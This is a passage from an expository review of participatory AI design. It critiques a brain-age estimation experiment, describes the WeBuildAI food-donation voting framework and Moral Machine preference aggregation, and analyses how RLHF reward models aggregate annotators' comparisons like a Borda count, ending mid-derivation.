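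The two systems were also tested differently. The age-adaptive ensemble's 3.19 comes from five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set. Its error ranged from 2.98 to 3.35 across the five rounds, which includes u-DemAI's 2.99 on a single split. That split may have been easy, since GoogLeNet's error on it was lower than in any of the five rounds. Compared with GoogLeNet on each system's own test, the age-adaptive ensemble reduced the error by 0.69 years and u-DemAI by 0.71. The seven-algorithm ensemble's 3.33 appears in the thesis beside both sets of results, which suggests that Zhang took it from the other team's publication instead of running that system on the new split.

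The contrast between expert and democratic design is also weak. Researchers made all the decisions in both cases, and the age-adaptive ensemble combines the same four kinds of model, again with weights that depend on age. It finds the weights by least squares, a standard statistical method, instead of a particle swarm.

### Preferences that nobody expressed

Zhang and Jiang gave every user the same equal weights. The thesis acknowledges that it only simulated preferences and that real users may disagree, give inconsistent feedback or change their minds, so the results may make the system look more stable than it would be in practice.

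According to the thesis, the system minimises half the mean absolute error plus half the age correlation, which strongly favours accuracy. GoogLeNet scores 2.02 on this measure and the custom network scores 2.24, so GoogLeNet is better, although its age correlation is more than twice as high. The custom network would score better only if users put more than about 75% of the weight on fairness. Zhang and Jiang could have tried several sets of weights, without recruiting anyone, to see whether the blend became fairer as the weight on fairness increased. They report only one set, so the experiment does not show that the system responds to preferences.

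### Age bands as clues to the answer

The system was supposed to estimate age, but it chose its service weights according to each person's true age band, which gives away part of the answer. Without seeing any scans, someone could guess 23 for everybody aged 16 to 30 and never be wrong by more than seven years. If ages were spread evenly across that band, the average error would be 3.7 years, the same as GoogLeNet's error over the whole sample.

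*Mind the gap* (De Lange, Anatürk and colleagues, 2022) reports a related effect in two large datasets. Mean absolute error was lower in samples with a narrower age range, because predictions lay closer to the group's average age.

The bands help u-DemAI even though it never guesses a fixed number. Suppose a service estimates a 20-year-old's age as 22 and a 70-year-old's as 63. No single weight can correct both estimates, but if the system knows the bands, it can multiply the first by 0.91 and the second by 1.11 to correct both. The published equations allow this rescaling because they do not require the service weights to add up to 1.

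Age bands cannot account for the whole result. In the 31–60 band, a fixed guess would be wrong by about 7.5 years on average if ages were spread evenly, so the scans clearly provided useful information. Zhang's results for the age-adaptive ensemble give a rough idea of how much each step contributes:

- The best single service had an error of 3.88 years.
- A simple average of all four services reduced this to 3.57.
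- One fitted set of weights for all ages reduced it to 3.52.
- Separate weights for many narrow age bands reduced it to 3.19.

Simple averaging and the age bands each accounted for almost half the improvement. The ensemble selects a band from the average of the four services' estimates, so it does not need a new person's true age. Zhang and Jiang do not report how u-DemAI performs with one set of weights for everyone, which would show how much being given the band improves its estimates.

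A doctor uses a brain-age estimate to see how far a patient's brain differs from what is normal at the patient's age. The doctor normally knows that age, so a system can legitimately use it, but a system that simply returned it would have no error and no medical value. Low error on healthy people is therefore not enough. The experiment included no patients with brain disease, so it could not show whether the gap between estimated and true age still revealed disease.

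The bands could also hide unfairness within a group. A system might overestimate the ages of people just over 30 and underestimate those of people approaching 60, yet have a similar average error in all three bands. The overall age correlation would then understate the problem. Zhang and Jiang give slopes within each band for the four single services but not for u-DemAI. u-DemAI also switches weights at the band boundaries, so a person's estimated brain age could jump on their 31st birthday.

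u-DemAI may also overestimate everyone's age. Zhang and Jiang write that it "always predicts higher than chronological age". If this is literally true, the average overestimate is 2.99 years, and subtracting that from every estimate would reduce the average error to 2.67 years or less. The thesis says only "slightly higher", so the original sentence may describe the general trend rather than every individual. A low age correlation cannot rule out such a bias, because if a service added exactly ten years to everyone's true age, its errors would have a slope and a spread of zero.

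### Correcting age bias without users

Researchers already have simple ways to reduce age bias. According to *A review of artificial intelligence-based brain age estimation*, most studies use a straight-line correction, and more complex curves give similar results. One version fits a line to the training data,

$$\hat{y} = \alpha y + \beta$$

and then replaces each new estimate $\hat{y}$ with $(\hat{y} - \beta)/\alpha$. This does not require the new person's true age. *ERMoE* (2025) tested such a correction on 797 people whose scans had not been used to fit it. The size of the age correlation fell from 0.287 to 0.125, while the mean absolute error barely changed, from 2.307 to 2.287 years.

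Another version does use the person's true age. It subtracts the gap that the line predicts for someone of that age, which can remove the correlation almost completely. *STST-JEPA* (2026), which estimates age from electrical recordings of the brain, reports a correlation of about 0.00004 after a linear correction and describes the corrected gap as unrelated to age "by construction". A correlation of 0.01 is therefore a weak sign of success for a system that also uses people's ages, and researchers can get a correlation that low without asking users anything.

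Corrections that use true age can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In *Age- and sex-divergent neurodevelopmental patterns revealed through structural magnetic resonance imaging features*, a correction reduced the average error for 179 people from 1.55 to 1.41 years. The researchers had fitted the correction to the same people, which they note can make the result slightly optimistic. *Deviation in development of dorsal association tracts during preadolescence* reports accuracy only for uncorrected estimates, to avoid overstating it, and *ERMoE* recommends reporting accuracy both with and without the correction.

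A straight-line fit can still leave errors at particular ages. *A multimodal ensemble stacking model improves brain age prediction* uses an "age-level" correction, which compares each person's brain-age gap with the gap expected in healthy people of the same age. Checking u-DemAI's errors age by age would show whether its three age bands hide bias.

### What a test with real users would need

Zhang proposes a study in which researchers and members of the public train and upload models, choose their own balance between accuracy and fairness, and give repeated feedback. Zhang also recognises that doctors may be too busy for this, and that patients and specialists may give feedback of very different quality.

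Such a study would have to ask questions that people can answer. Few patients could weight a Pearson coefficient, but many could say whether they would accept six more months of average error to make the system equally reliable for young and old. Before collecting the answers, the researchers would also need to choose a rule for aggregating them, since the definition lacks one.

The most important comparison would be between a blend fitted to the users' weights and one fitted to the designers' weights. Both should use the same four services and the same information about age, with one set of scans for fitting the blends and another for testing them. Zhang and Jiang describe only a two-way split and do not say which part the swarm used. Users could then vote between the two blends without knowing which was which, as players did in the investment game. If the blends were almost identical, or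 users preferred the designers' version, asking users for their priorities would have achieved little, however accurate the estimates were.

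## Stakeholders' votes in allocating donated food

Researchers in the brain-age experiment assigned everyone the same priorities, but for *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year asking people for their own. They worked with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that passes on surplus food, and with its donors, volunteers and recipient organisations. Each participant helped build a statistical model of their own judgement. For every donation, the models rank the possible recipients and a Borda count combines the rankings. This gives the framework a way to reach a decision when users disagree, which u-DemAI lacked.

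Grocery stores and other donors call 412 Food Rescue when they have food that will soon expire. A dispatcher finds an organisation to take it, such as a food pantry or a shelter, and a volunteer drives it there. On a busy day each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place and often settled for a convenient recipient. As a result, 20% of recipients received 70% of donations. The nonprofit wanted an algorithm that would reduce this work and spread the food more fairly. Sending food to the nearest recipient saves volunteers' time, but donors are often in wealthier areas, so the neediest recipients may be further away. The participants had to decide how much further volunteers should drive to reach a needier recipient.

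The 23 participants were three employees of 412 Food Rescue, eight people from recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers, with a couple who took part together counted as one volunteer. All but one were white. The people who eat the food did not take part, so staff at the recipient organisations represented their interests. Lee and colleagues reasoned that these clients rarely know how the service works, and 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them.

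### A model of each participant

Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, in *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, had already studied what these groups considered fair. From the factors that people had mentioned, the WeBuildAI team kept the most common ones for which reliable data existed. That left eight features:

- travel time
- the number of clients a recipient serves
- clients' access to fresh food
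- local income
- the local poverty rate
- weeks since the recipient's last donation
- its total donations over three months
- whether the food was a common type, such as bread

The team left out addresses and types of organisation, because these might hint at clients' race, gender or age and prompt biased answers.

Participants then saw pairs of imaginary recipients with random features and chose which should get a donation. They answered 40 to 50 of these questions in an hour while thinking aloud. To turn the answers into a model, the team assumed that each person weighs up the features and that some randomness affects their choice. If $x$ and $z$ are the features of two recipients, and $\beta_i$ is the list of participant $i$'s weights, then

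$$\Pr(i \text{ chooses } x \text{ over } z) = \Phi\big(\beta_i^{\top} x - \beta_i^{\top} z\big)$$

The score $\beta_i^{\top} x$ is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its weight. The cumulative normal distribution, $\Phi$, converts the difference between two scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 84%.

Suppose someone's weights are −2 for travel time and 1.5 for poverty, with both features on a scale from 0 to 1. A nearby recipient with a travel time of 0.2 and a poverty level of 0.3 scores 0.05. A poorer, more distant one with a travel time of 0.5 and a poverty level of 0.9 scores 0.35. The model predicts that this person will choose the poorer recipient about 62% of the time.

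Participants could also write their own rule by giving points to each feature, and 15 did so. Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their learned model. Finally, the 15 compared their learned model with their own rule. A researcher showed them unlabelled graphs of both and went through the cases where the two disagreed with each other or with the participant's answers to 50 new questions. Ten chose the learned model and five chose their own rule.

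Lee and colleagues report both models' accuracy on the new questions for 14 people. The learned models predicted 83% of answers on average and the handwritten rules 78%. But the learned models' accuracy ranged from 56% to 94%, and the handwritten rule did better for three of the five volunteers. The other eight participants left the study before they could choose between models, mostly because their schedules or jobs had changed. The final algorithm still used their learned models to cast votes.

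### Dividing the votes

All but one of the participants thought that a person's voting power should depend on their role. The researchers asked how much each group should have and averaged the answers. They then divided each group's votes equally among its members:

| Group | Participants | Votes out of 100 | Votes per participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 412 Food Rescue staff | 3 | 46 | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 24 | 3.0 |
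| Volunteers | 6 | 19 | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 11 | 1.8 |

The algorithm multiplies the Borda points from each model by that participant's number of votes before adding them up.

Participants gave staff the most power because staff run the service and know it best. Nearly everyone, including the donors, ranked donors last or joint last, since a donor's role ends when the food leaves their premises. Participants chose this inequality themselves, though the researchers had decided whom to ask and how to combine the answers. Staff also have more influence than their 46 votes give them, because a dispatcher makes the final choice. The algorithm only recommends twelve recipients and shows each one's score and average rank in each group.

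Lee and colleagues think that strategic voting is virtually impossible in this system, because each model takes part in many unpredictable decisions. But recipients may still be able to vote strategically. A food pantry's manager knows how many clients the pantry serves and how poor its area is, and could favour similar organisations in every answer.

### Results for food and for trust

The team ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared its choices with what dispatchers had actually done:

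| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of donations per recipient | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Donations going to the least-served half of recipients | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm thus shared the food more equally and sent more of it to poorer areas, with slightly shorter journeys. Choosing recipients at random would have been even more equal, with a Gini coefficient of 0.32, but would not have favoured poorer areas.

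The simulation was somewhat easier than a dispatcher's job. It excluded recipients that were closed or did not take the type of food, but a real recipient might also not answer the phone or might already have enough. The simulation also did not include an algorithm designed by experts for comparison. An expert using the same eight features could have given extra weight to recipients that had waited longest, and would probably have spread donations more evenly too. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of the participants' votes from that of using any sensible formula.

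The evidence that participation affected trust is more direct, though it comes from interviews without a control group. All the participants interviewed said that including several groups made the algorithm seem fairer and increased their trust in it and in 412 Food Rescue. One volunteer trusted the organisation less after seeing that its staff gave little weight to poverty, income and food access, but still trusted the algorithm. A donor considered the algorithm fair because he knew and trusted the researchers, a relationship that a larger deployment could not easily reproduce.

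Staff had assumed that volunteers cared most about short journeys, but learned from the models that some gave recipients' needs equal weight. One employee suspected that the organisation had been hearing mainly from people who complained.

### Voting on a self-driving car's choices

WeBuildAI took its basic design from *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2017). That paper used data from the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asks which group of people or animals it should spare. A session contains 13 of these dilemmas. The features are whether the potential victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many there are, and how many are of each of 20 types, such as elderly men, female doctors and dogs. The dataset has 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778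 voters, or about 14 each.

The system learns a list of weights for every voter, using the same formula as WeBuildAI. A car in an emergency would not have time to consult 1.3 million models, so the team averages the weights in advance:

$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \beta_i$$

In a new case, the system chooses the option $x$ with the highest score $\hat{\beta}^{\top} x$. Noothigattu and colleagues intend the system only for dilemmas that the car cannot avoid and the law does not settle.

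Choosing the option with the highest score provably gives the same result as many voting rules. The proof treats the averaged model as a large imaginary electorate, in which every voter starts from the same scores and adds their own random noise. Option $a$ "swap-dominates" option $b$ if every ranking with $a$ above $b$ is at least as common as the same ranking with the two swapped. For example, the ranking $a, c, b$ must be at least as common as $b, c, a$. In this electorate, an option with a higher score always swap-dominates one with a lower score.

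A voting rule is "swap-dominance efficient" if it never selects $b$ without also selecting $a$ when $a$ swap-dominates $b$. A rule has this property if it treats all voters alike and all options alike, and never penalises an option for moving up someone's ranking. Most familiar rules qualify, including the Borda count and choosing the option with the most first places. The option with the highest score therefore wins or ties for first under all these rules. With the Borda count, removing losing options cannot change the winner, so adding a slightly worse copy of an option would not help that option win.

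This guarantee avoids the problem of different rules picking different winners only because averaging has replaced the real voters with ones who all share a single set of scores. Suppose two voters have a weight of 1 on some feature, a third has a weight of −3, and option A has one more unit of that feature than option B. The first two voters would each choose A 84% of the time and the third almost never, so A would get 56% of the votes on average. Yet the averaged weight is −1/3, so the system would select B.

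Such cases seem to be rare in the Moral Machine data. In 3,000 test cases with two options, the averaged model agreed with a Borda count of rankings sampled from individual voters' models 98.2% of the time. With ten options, the figure was 95.1%. The test did not check whether the individual models matched the voters they represented.

### Imagined dilemmas and considered values

Someone judging 13 imaginary accidents on a website may not be expressing values they would stand by. *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) notes that Edmond Awad, one of the website's researchers, said its original purpose was purely descriptive, yet the voting system uses the same data to automate decisions. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) adds that a popular decision is not necessarily an ethical one. Designers who leave out race and ethnicity to prevent discriminatory results are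 making an ethical choice of their own.

Noothigattu and colleagues accept that visitors may be hasty or poorly informed, and that using gender or profession to decide who lives is contentious. They reply that ethicists have not agreed on principles, and that designers could add principles as ethicists agree on them and use the vote only where those give no answer. They also expect much of the noise to cancel out across so many voters. That is reasonable for random carelessness, but averaging would not remove a prejudice that most voters share.

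WeBuildAI offers a better reply because its participants knew the service and had time to reconsider. One volunteer had sometimes favoured larger organisations and sometimes smaller ones, but decided while writing a rule that size should not matter. How participants were asked still affected their answers. An employee's handwritten rule favoured poor areas, while her answers to the comparisons favoured short journeys. She chose the model learned from her answers because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. The handwritten rule may have been closer to her ideals, but she made the choice herself after seeing both.

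Software can also prompt this kind of reflection. *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024) introduces a chatbot that asks people to judge examples, guesses their reasons and suggests other features to consider. In two studies with 30 people, it captured their individual views significantly more accurately than simpler systems. Only nine of the participants were in the study on self-driving cars.

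### How well the models represent their voters

Another objection is that a learned model may vote differently from the person it represents, even if that person has thought carefully. Fourteen answers are too few to determine a Moral Machine voter's 23 weights. In Noothigattu and colleagues' simulations with 20 features, models learned from 30 comparisons per voter led to the right winner only 74.6% of the time, compared with 88.2% for 100 comparisons. Noothigattu and colleagues point to later work that improved predictions by assuming that voters' weights come from a common distribution. This lets each model draw on everyone's data but pulls unusual voters' models towards the average.

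More data would not help if people do not reason by adding up weighted features. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about who should receive a donor kidney. Half used thresholds or other non-linear rules, and four changed their opinions during the interview. The same difficulty arose in WeBuildAI, where participants' own rules often changed in steps, but a learned model might give steadily more credit to larger organisations even though the participant disagreed.

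Lee and colleagues also tried neural networks and decision trees, but the linear model was the most accurate. Newer methods may do better. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) describes models that first learn how a person interprets each feature and then how they reach a decision. The models achieved high accuracy on choices about kidney allocation from two small studies.

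A model can also become wrong because the person changes. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (*On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, 2024) asked people the same questions about kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. On controversial cases, participants departed from their usual answer about 10–18% of the time. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (*Moral Change or Noise?*, 2025) followed 404 people over three to five sessions and found rates of 6–20%, with more changes in cases with more trade-offs. They also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session. The further apart two sessions were, the less their models agreed, although the correlation was weak (−0.12).

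One type of personal model had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people whose answers and fitted models were both relatively unstable than for the 147 who were stable on both measures. In three of four tests, its errors for the unstable group also increased with time since training.

These results partly explain the voter models' errors, since no model can perfectly predict someone who answers the same question in two ways. They also make it harder to say what an accurate model would be. Some participants relied on fewer features in later sessions, perhaps because they had worked out what mattered or because they were tired. A designer should probably follow the later answers in the first case and the earlier ones in the second, but cannot tell the two cases apart from choices alone. Keswani and colleagues therefore recommend also asking people for their reasons.

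The consequences depend on the size of the electorate. Neither kidney study measured whether the combined result was unstable, and individual changes may largely cancel out among 1.3 million voters. They are less likely to cancel out in WeBuildAI, where one employee's model has over 15% of the votes. Letting people inspect and update their models, as Lee and colleagues planned to do online, would address changes of mind and errors in the original model, but it would require people to keep checking.

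### Use after the studies

Noothigattu and colleagues presented their system as a proof of concept and did not report using it in a vehicle. WeBuildAI's published results come from past donations, with a field trial planned as the next step. 412 Food Rescue now uses a tool called Suggested Nonprofits, which grew out of research with Lee. *Harnessing Data for Fairer Food Distribution*, by the developers of the Food Rescue Hero platform, explains that the tool first removes recipients that are closed or cannot take the food, then favours those that are nearby or have not received a donation for a while. It does not mention participants' models or a Borda count.

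The tool does not yet use local data on food insecurity either, because the data have geographical gaps. In the study, every group's average model had favoured recipients in greater need. Ridge reports in *People Over Algorithms* that donations to the quarter of sites receiving the fewest have doubled since the tool's launch, but gives no comparison group. Dispatchers still make the final decision.

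Going by this description, the tool in use is closer to what Lee and colleagues call "mediated" participation, in which stakeholders inform the designers but the organisation keeps full control of the algorithm. Lee's research group is still pursuing the direct version. According to UT Austin's *Current Projects* page, it is exploring how to scale up the participatory framework with an international food rescue organisation.

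## Language-model rewards learned from many people's comparisons

In WeBuildAI, each participant had a separate model, and a Borda count then combined the models' rankings. Companies that train chatbots usually pool people's judgements much earlier. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a single scoring function to everyone's answers. Researchers usually treat this fitting as a statistical way to recover one shared standard from noisy judgements. Halpern and colleagues explain that when annotators disagree, it combines their preferences and behaves much like the Borda count.

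### From comparisons to a response policy

An annotator reads a prompt and two responses, then chooses the better response. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a function that gives any response a score. The usual version is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response $y$ a reward $r(y)$ and assumes that only the difference between two rewards matters:

$$\Pr(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

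Here $y \succ y'$ means that an annotator prefers $y$ to $y'$. Equal rewards predict an even split, a lead of 1 predicts that 73% will choose the higher-scoring response, and a lead of 3 predicts 95%. Training looks for the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely, which means minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = \sum \log\left(1 + e^{-(r(y^+) - r(y^-))}\right)$$

The sum covers every comparison, where $y^+$ is the response the annotator chose and $y^-$ the one they rejected. A comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the chosen response's reward is 1 higher than the rejected one's, and 1.31 if it is 1 lower.

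Developers then train the language model itself. Its response policy, $\pi$, is the set of probabilities with which it gives each possible response to a prompt. Training looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

The second term is a penalty for drifting from the base model, the version that existed before this stage of training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when two policies are identical, and it grows as the new policy favours responses that the base model rarely gave. The best policy multiplies each of the base model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward:

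$$\pi^{*}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\lambda}$$

When $\lambda$ is small, even a slight lead in reward shifts most of the probability to one response.

The Bradley–Terry model gives each response a single reward that doesn't depend on who is judging. If 60% of annotators prefer one response, the model treats all the annotators as one judge who would choose it 60% of the time. This is reasonable if the other 40% overlooked a factual error, but not if they wanted something different from the response.

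### Why rewards follow the Borda count

To isolate the voting rule, suppose that developers know exactly what share of people prefer each response to each of the others, and that the reward model can give every response any score. Let $P(y,z)$ be the share who prefer $y$ to $z$, with $P(y,y) = 1/2$, and let $D(z)$ be the probability of drawing $z$ for a comparison. A response's Borda score is its average share of the vote against a randomly drawn opponent:

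$$\text{Borda}(y) = \sum_z D(z)\, P(y,z)$$

If every response is equally likely to appear, this gives the same order as an ordinary Borda count. The loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\sum_{y,z} D(y)\,D(z)\,P(y,z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

Provided that some finite set of rewards $r^{*}$ minimises this loss, those rewards put the responses in order of their Borda scores. The proof that Halpern and colleagues give has four steps:

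1. At the minimum, the derivative of the loss with respect to each reward is zero. For response $y$, this means $D(y) \sum_z D(z)\big[\sigma(r^{*}(y) - r^{*}(z)) - P(y,z)\big] = 0$.
2. Dividing by $D(y)$ and rearranging gives $\text{Borda}(y) = \sum_z D(z)\,\sigma(r^{*}(y) - r^{*}(z))$. The model may misjudge particular pairs, but it gets each response's average share of the vote exactly right.
3. Define $f(t) = \sum_z D(z)\,\sigma(t - r^{*}(z))$. Every term rises with $t$, so $f$ does too, and step 2 says that $\text{Borda}(y) = f(r^{*}(y))$.
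4. An increasing function preserves order, so one response has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher reward.

Ernst Zermelo published the equation in step 2 in a 1929 paper on calculating tournament results.

In the earlier example, three of five users rank versions X, Y and Z in that order, and the other two rank them Y, Z, X. If X, Y and Z are now three responses that appear equally often in comparisons, fitting the Bradley–Terry model gives these rewards (only the differences matter, so Z's is set to 0):

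| Response | Borda score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0.57 | 1.24 |
| Y | 0.63 | 1.55 |
| Z | 0.30 | 0 |

Y gets the highest reward, and the model predicts that 58% of people prefer it to X, although 60% prefer X. This happens because everyone prefers Y to Z but only 60% prefer X to Z, and a single set of rewards must fit all three comparisons. If the base model gave the three responses equally often, a policy trained with $\lambda = 1$ would give Y 51% of the time and X 38%. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it would give Y over 95% of the time.

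The winner also depends on how often Z appears. Subtracting one Borda score from the other gives

$$\text{Borda}(Y) - \text{Borda}(X) = 0.5\,D(Z) - 0.1$$

So Y beats X only if Z makes up more than a fifth of the sampled responses. If a developer filtered out most of the weak responses before annotators saw them, X would win, even though nobody's opinion had changed.

Cleaning the data can have the same effect. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers keep only the majority's answer for each pair and discard the rest as noise. This replaces the Borda count with Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority votes they win. X wins both of its votes, so it would now get the highest reward.

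### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often word the same answer in several ways, so annotators may see one answer many times. Suppose three rewordings of X are added to the sample in the example, and all six responses are equally likely to appear. Z's share of the sample falls from a third to a sixth, and X overtakes Y. Adding three rewordings of Y instead would also make Y lose to X.

Conitzer and colleagues had warned that adding near-copies of an option can change the result of a Borda count, and reward models have the same weakness. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang turned this concern into a formal test, which standard Bradley–Terry training fails. When a near-copy of a response is added to the sample, the copy should get nearly the same reward as the original, and no other reward should change much.

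Their fix gives each sampled response $y$ a uniqueness weight $w(y)$. They treat all possible responses as points in a space, and the weight is the share of that space closer to $y$ than to any other sampled response. They then multiply the loss for each pair by the two responses' weights and add a small penalty for large rewards. If X, Y and Z each began with a third of the space, the four versions of X would divide X's third between them. Z would keep its third, and Y would stay ahead.

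Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted method passes the test as long as people's preferences change gradually across the space. Whether they do depends on the embedding, the list of numbers that represents each response as a point. Two pieces of medical advice that differ only by the word "not" might have similar embeddings even though they mean opposite things to a patient. With this method, developers do not have to remove every duplicate, but they have to decide which responses count as similar.

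### A unanimous preference reversed

When every response can have any score, Bradley–Terry training respects unanimity: if everyone prefers one response to another, it gets a higher reward. But a practical reward model must also score responses that no annotator has seen, so it computes the score from features of the text. In the simplest version,

$$r(y) = \theta \cdot \phi(y)$$

where $\phi(y)$ is a fixed list of features and training chooses only the weights $\theta$. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that such a model can give the lower reward to a response that everybody prefers.

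*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) explains the counterexample, which needs only two features. In it, two of three annotators value both features equally, while the third dislikes the first feature and does not care about the second.

| Response | Features | Utility for each of the two | Utility for the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 |
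| B | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

The two rank the responses A, B, C and the third ranks them C, B, A, so every pair splits two to one. The best fit puts equal gaps of about 0.47 between A and B and between B and C. A has one more unit of the first feature than B, so that feature's weight must be 0.47. B has one more unit of both features than C, so the two weights must add up to 0.47, and the second feature's weight must be zero.

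A response D with features (−0.1, 0.2) has a utility of 0.1 for all three annotators, so they all prefer it to C. But D's reward is about −0.05 and C's is 0, so the reward ranks C above D. This reversal remains in Ge and colleagues' full construction, where the data include near-copies of all three responses, so asking the annotators to compare C and D may not fix it.

Hollender and Kraiczy explain the reversal with the idea of a budget. When people disagree about a pair, a large gap in reward adds a lot to the loss because it gives the minority's choices a very low probability. Disagreement therefore limits how large the weights can grow. How training uses this budget depends mostly on comparisons that are common or involve very different responses. C and D are almost identical, so ranking them wrongly adds little to the loss.

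Thousands of annotators rarely all agree, so Hollender and Kraiczy think the result matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, as in constitutional AI. A response could then earn a higher reward than another despite being less helpful and more toxic. They also prove that the problem can still arise with more flexible reward models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer and a limit on their weights.

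### The cost of enforcing voting axioms

Hollender and Kraiczy's remedy is to change the data. They show that, under suitable assumptions, a linear reward respects unanimity if the comparisons cover every direction in the feature space equally and the two responses in each pair are always the same distance apart. The guarantee extends to responses that nobody has compared. Even with such data, the reward can contradict majority preferences that contain no cycles. A language model's responses are also unlikely to be spread so evenly, so developers would have to select or reweight the comparisons. The theorem does not cover data that are only roughly uniform.

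Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, keep the data as they are and change the reward. They add a separate correction $\varepsilon_y$ to the score of each response:

$$r(y) = \theta \cdot \phi(y) + \varepsilon_y$$

The method finds the smallest total correction that makes the rewards agree with every unanimous preference and every majority preference. If the majorities form a Condorcet cycle, it drops enough majority preferences to break the cycle but keeps all the unanimous ones.

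Suppose three responses have only one feature, with values of 0, 1 and 2. A linear reward can rank them in ascending or descending order of that feature, so the middle response can never come first. If a majority prefers it to both of the others, a weight of 1 and a correction of 1.001 give it a reward of 2.001, just above the next-highest response's reward of 2.

The total correction measures how far the features fall short of capturing what people want. In the worst case, with a fixed minimum gap between rewards, it grows with the square of the number of responses. In practice, each correction applies to only one known response, so a newly written response has none and developers can deploy only the linear part. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore designed a second method that also penalises the linear part for each preference it violates. On a dataset of real annotators' preferences, its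 linear reward had 16.12% fewer violations than a linear Bradley–Terry model, but most of the violations remained. Enforcing the axioms during training therefore did not guarantee that the deployed reward satisfied them.

Developers could use richer features instead, but these can also add error. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) divides a reward model's avoidable error into two parts. One comes from information lost when the features cannot distinguish two responses, and the other comes from forcing conflicting preferences into a single ranking. The paper shows that richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second.

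Suppose two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. To predict these majorities, each response would need a reward $\log 2$, or about 0.69, higher than the next. The three gaps would add up to 2.08, but reward differences around a cycle must sum to zero. If the features cannot distinguish A from C, the cycle disappears from the data. B then wins exactly half its comparisons with the merged pair, and equal rewards fit this perfectly. In both cases the best reward model gives all three responses the same score, so the features change the kind of error but not the total.

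In other cases the total does change. Dong and colleagues ran experiments on synthetic data and on three real datasets of preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. The error was often lowest with an intermediate number of features, and the best number depended on the dataset. They also proved that training the features and the reward together is not guaranteed to find the best balance.

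### How strongly people care

A comparison records which response someone prefers but not by how much. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much utility this missing information can cost. They give each person $i$ a utility $u_i(y)$ between 0 and 1 for every response and assume that people choose with some randomness:

$$\Pr(i \text{ prefers } y \text{ to } z) = \sigma\big(\eta\,(u_i(y) - u_i(z))\big)$$

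The noise parameter $\eta$ determines how reliably people choose the response with the higher utility. If the utilities differ by 1, someone chooses the better response 73% of the time at $\eta = 1$ and more than 99.99% of the time at $\eta = 10$.

Let $\bar{u}(y)$ be the average utility of response $y$ across the population, and $\bar{u}(\pi)$ the average under policy $\pi$. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average to the average it delivers:

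$$\text{distortion} = \sup_{\text{populations}} \frac{\max_y \bar{u}(y)}{\bar{u}(\pi)}$$

A distortion of 1 would mean the method always finds the best response. A distortion of 5 means some population could have had five times as much utility.

Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose $\eta = 10$, and 4.8% of people have a utility of 1 for response A and 0 for every other response. The other 95.2% have a utility of 0 for A and 0.01 for every other response. When A is compared with another response, the small group almost always chooses A, and the large group chooses the other response 52.5% of the time. Overall, A is chosen about half the time. Every other pair also splits evenly, so the pooled comparisons do not distinguish A from the rest. Yet A's average utility is about 0.048, five times the average of about 0.0095 for each other response.

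With many responses, any method that sees only such data will almost certainly miss A. Gölz and colleagues use this kind of population to prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$K = \frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\eta}}{1 - e^{-\eta}}$$

which is close to $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. A method that chooses among responses at random, called maximal lotteries, reaches this limit. RLHF does worse. Without the KL penalty, its distortion is at least about $\eta$ when $\eta$ is large, and never more than $K^2$, which is of order $\eta^2$.

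The upper bound comes from replacing the curve $\sigma$ with straight lines. Let $L = 1/4$ be the curve's slope at zero, and let $\ell = (\sigma(\eta) - \tfrac{1}{2})/\eta$ be its average slope between 0 and $\eta$. Gölz and colleagues show that for any two responses,

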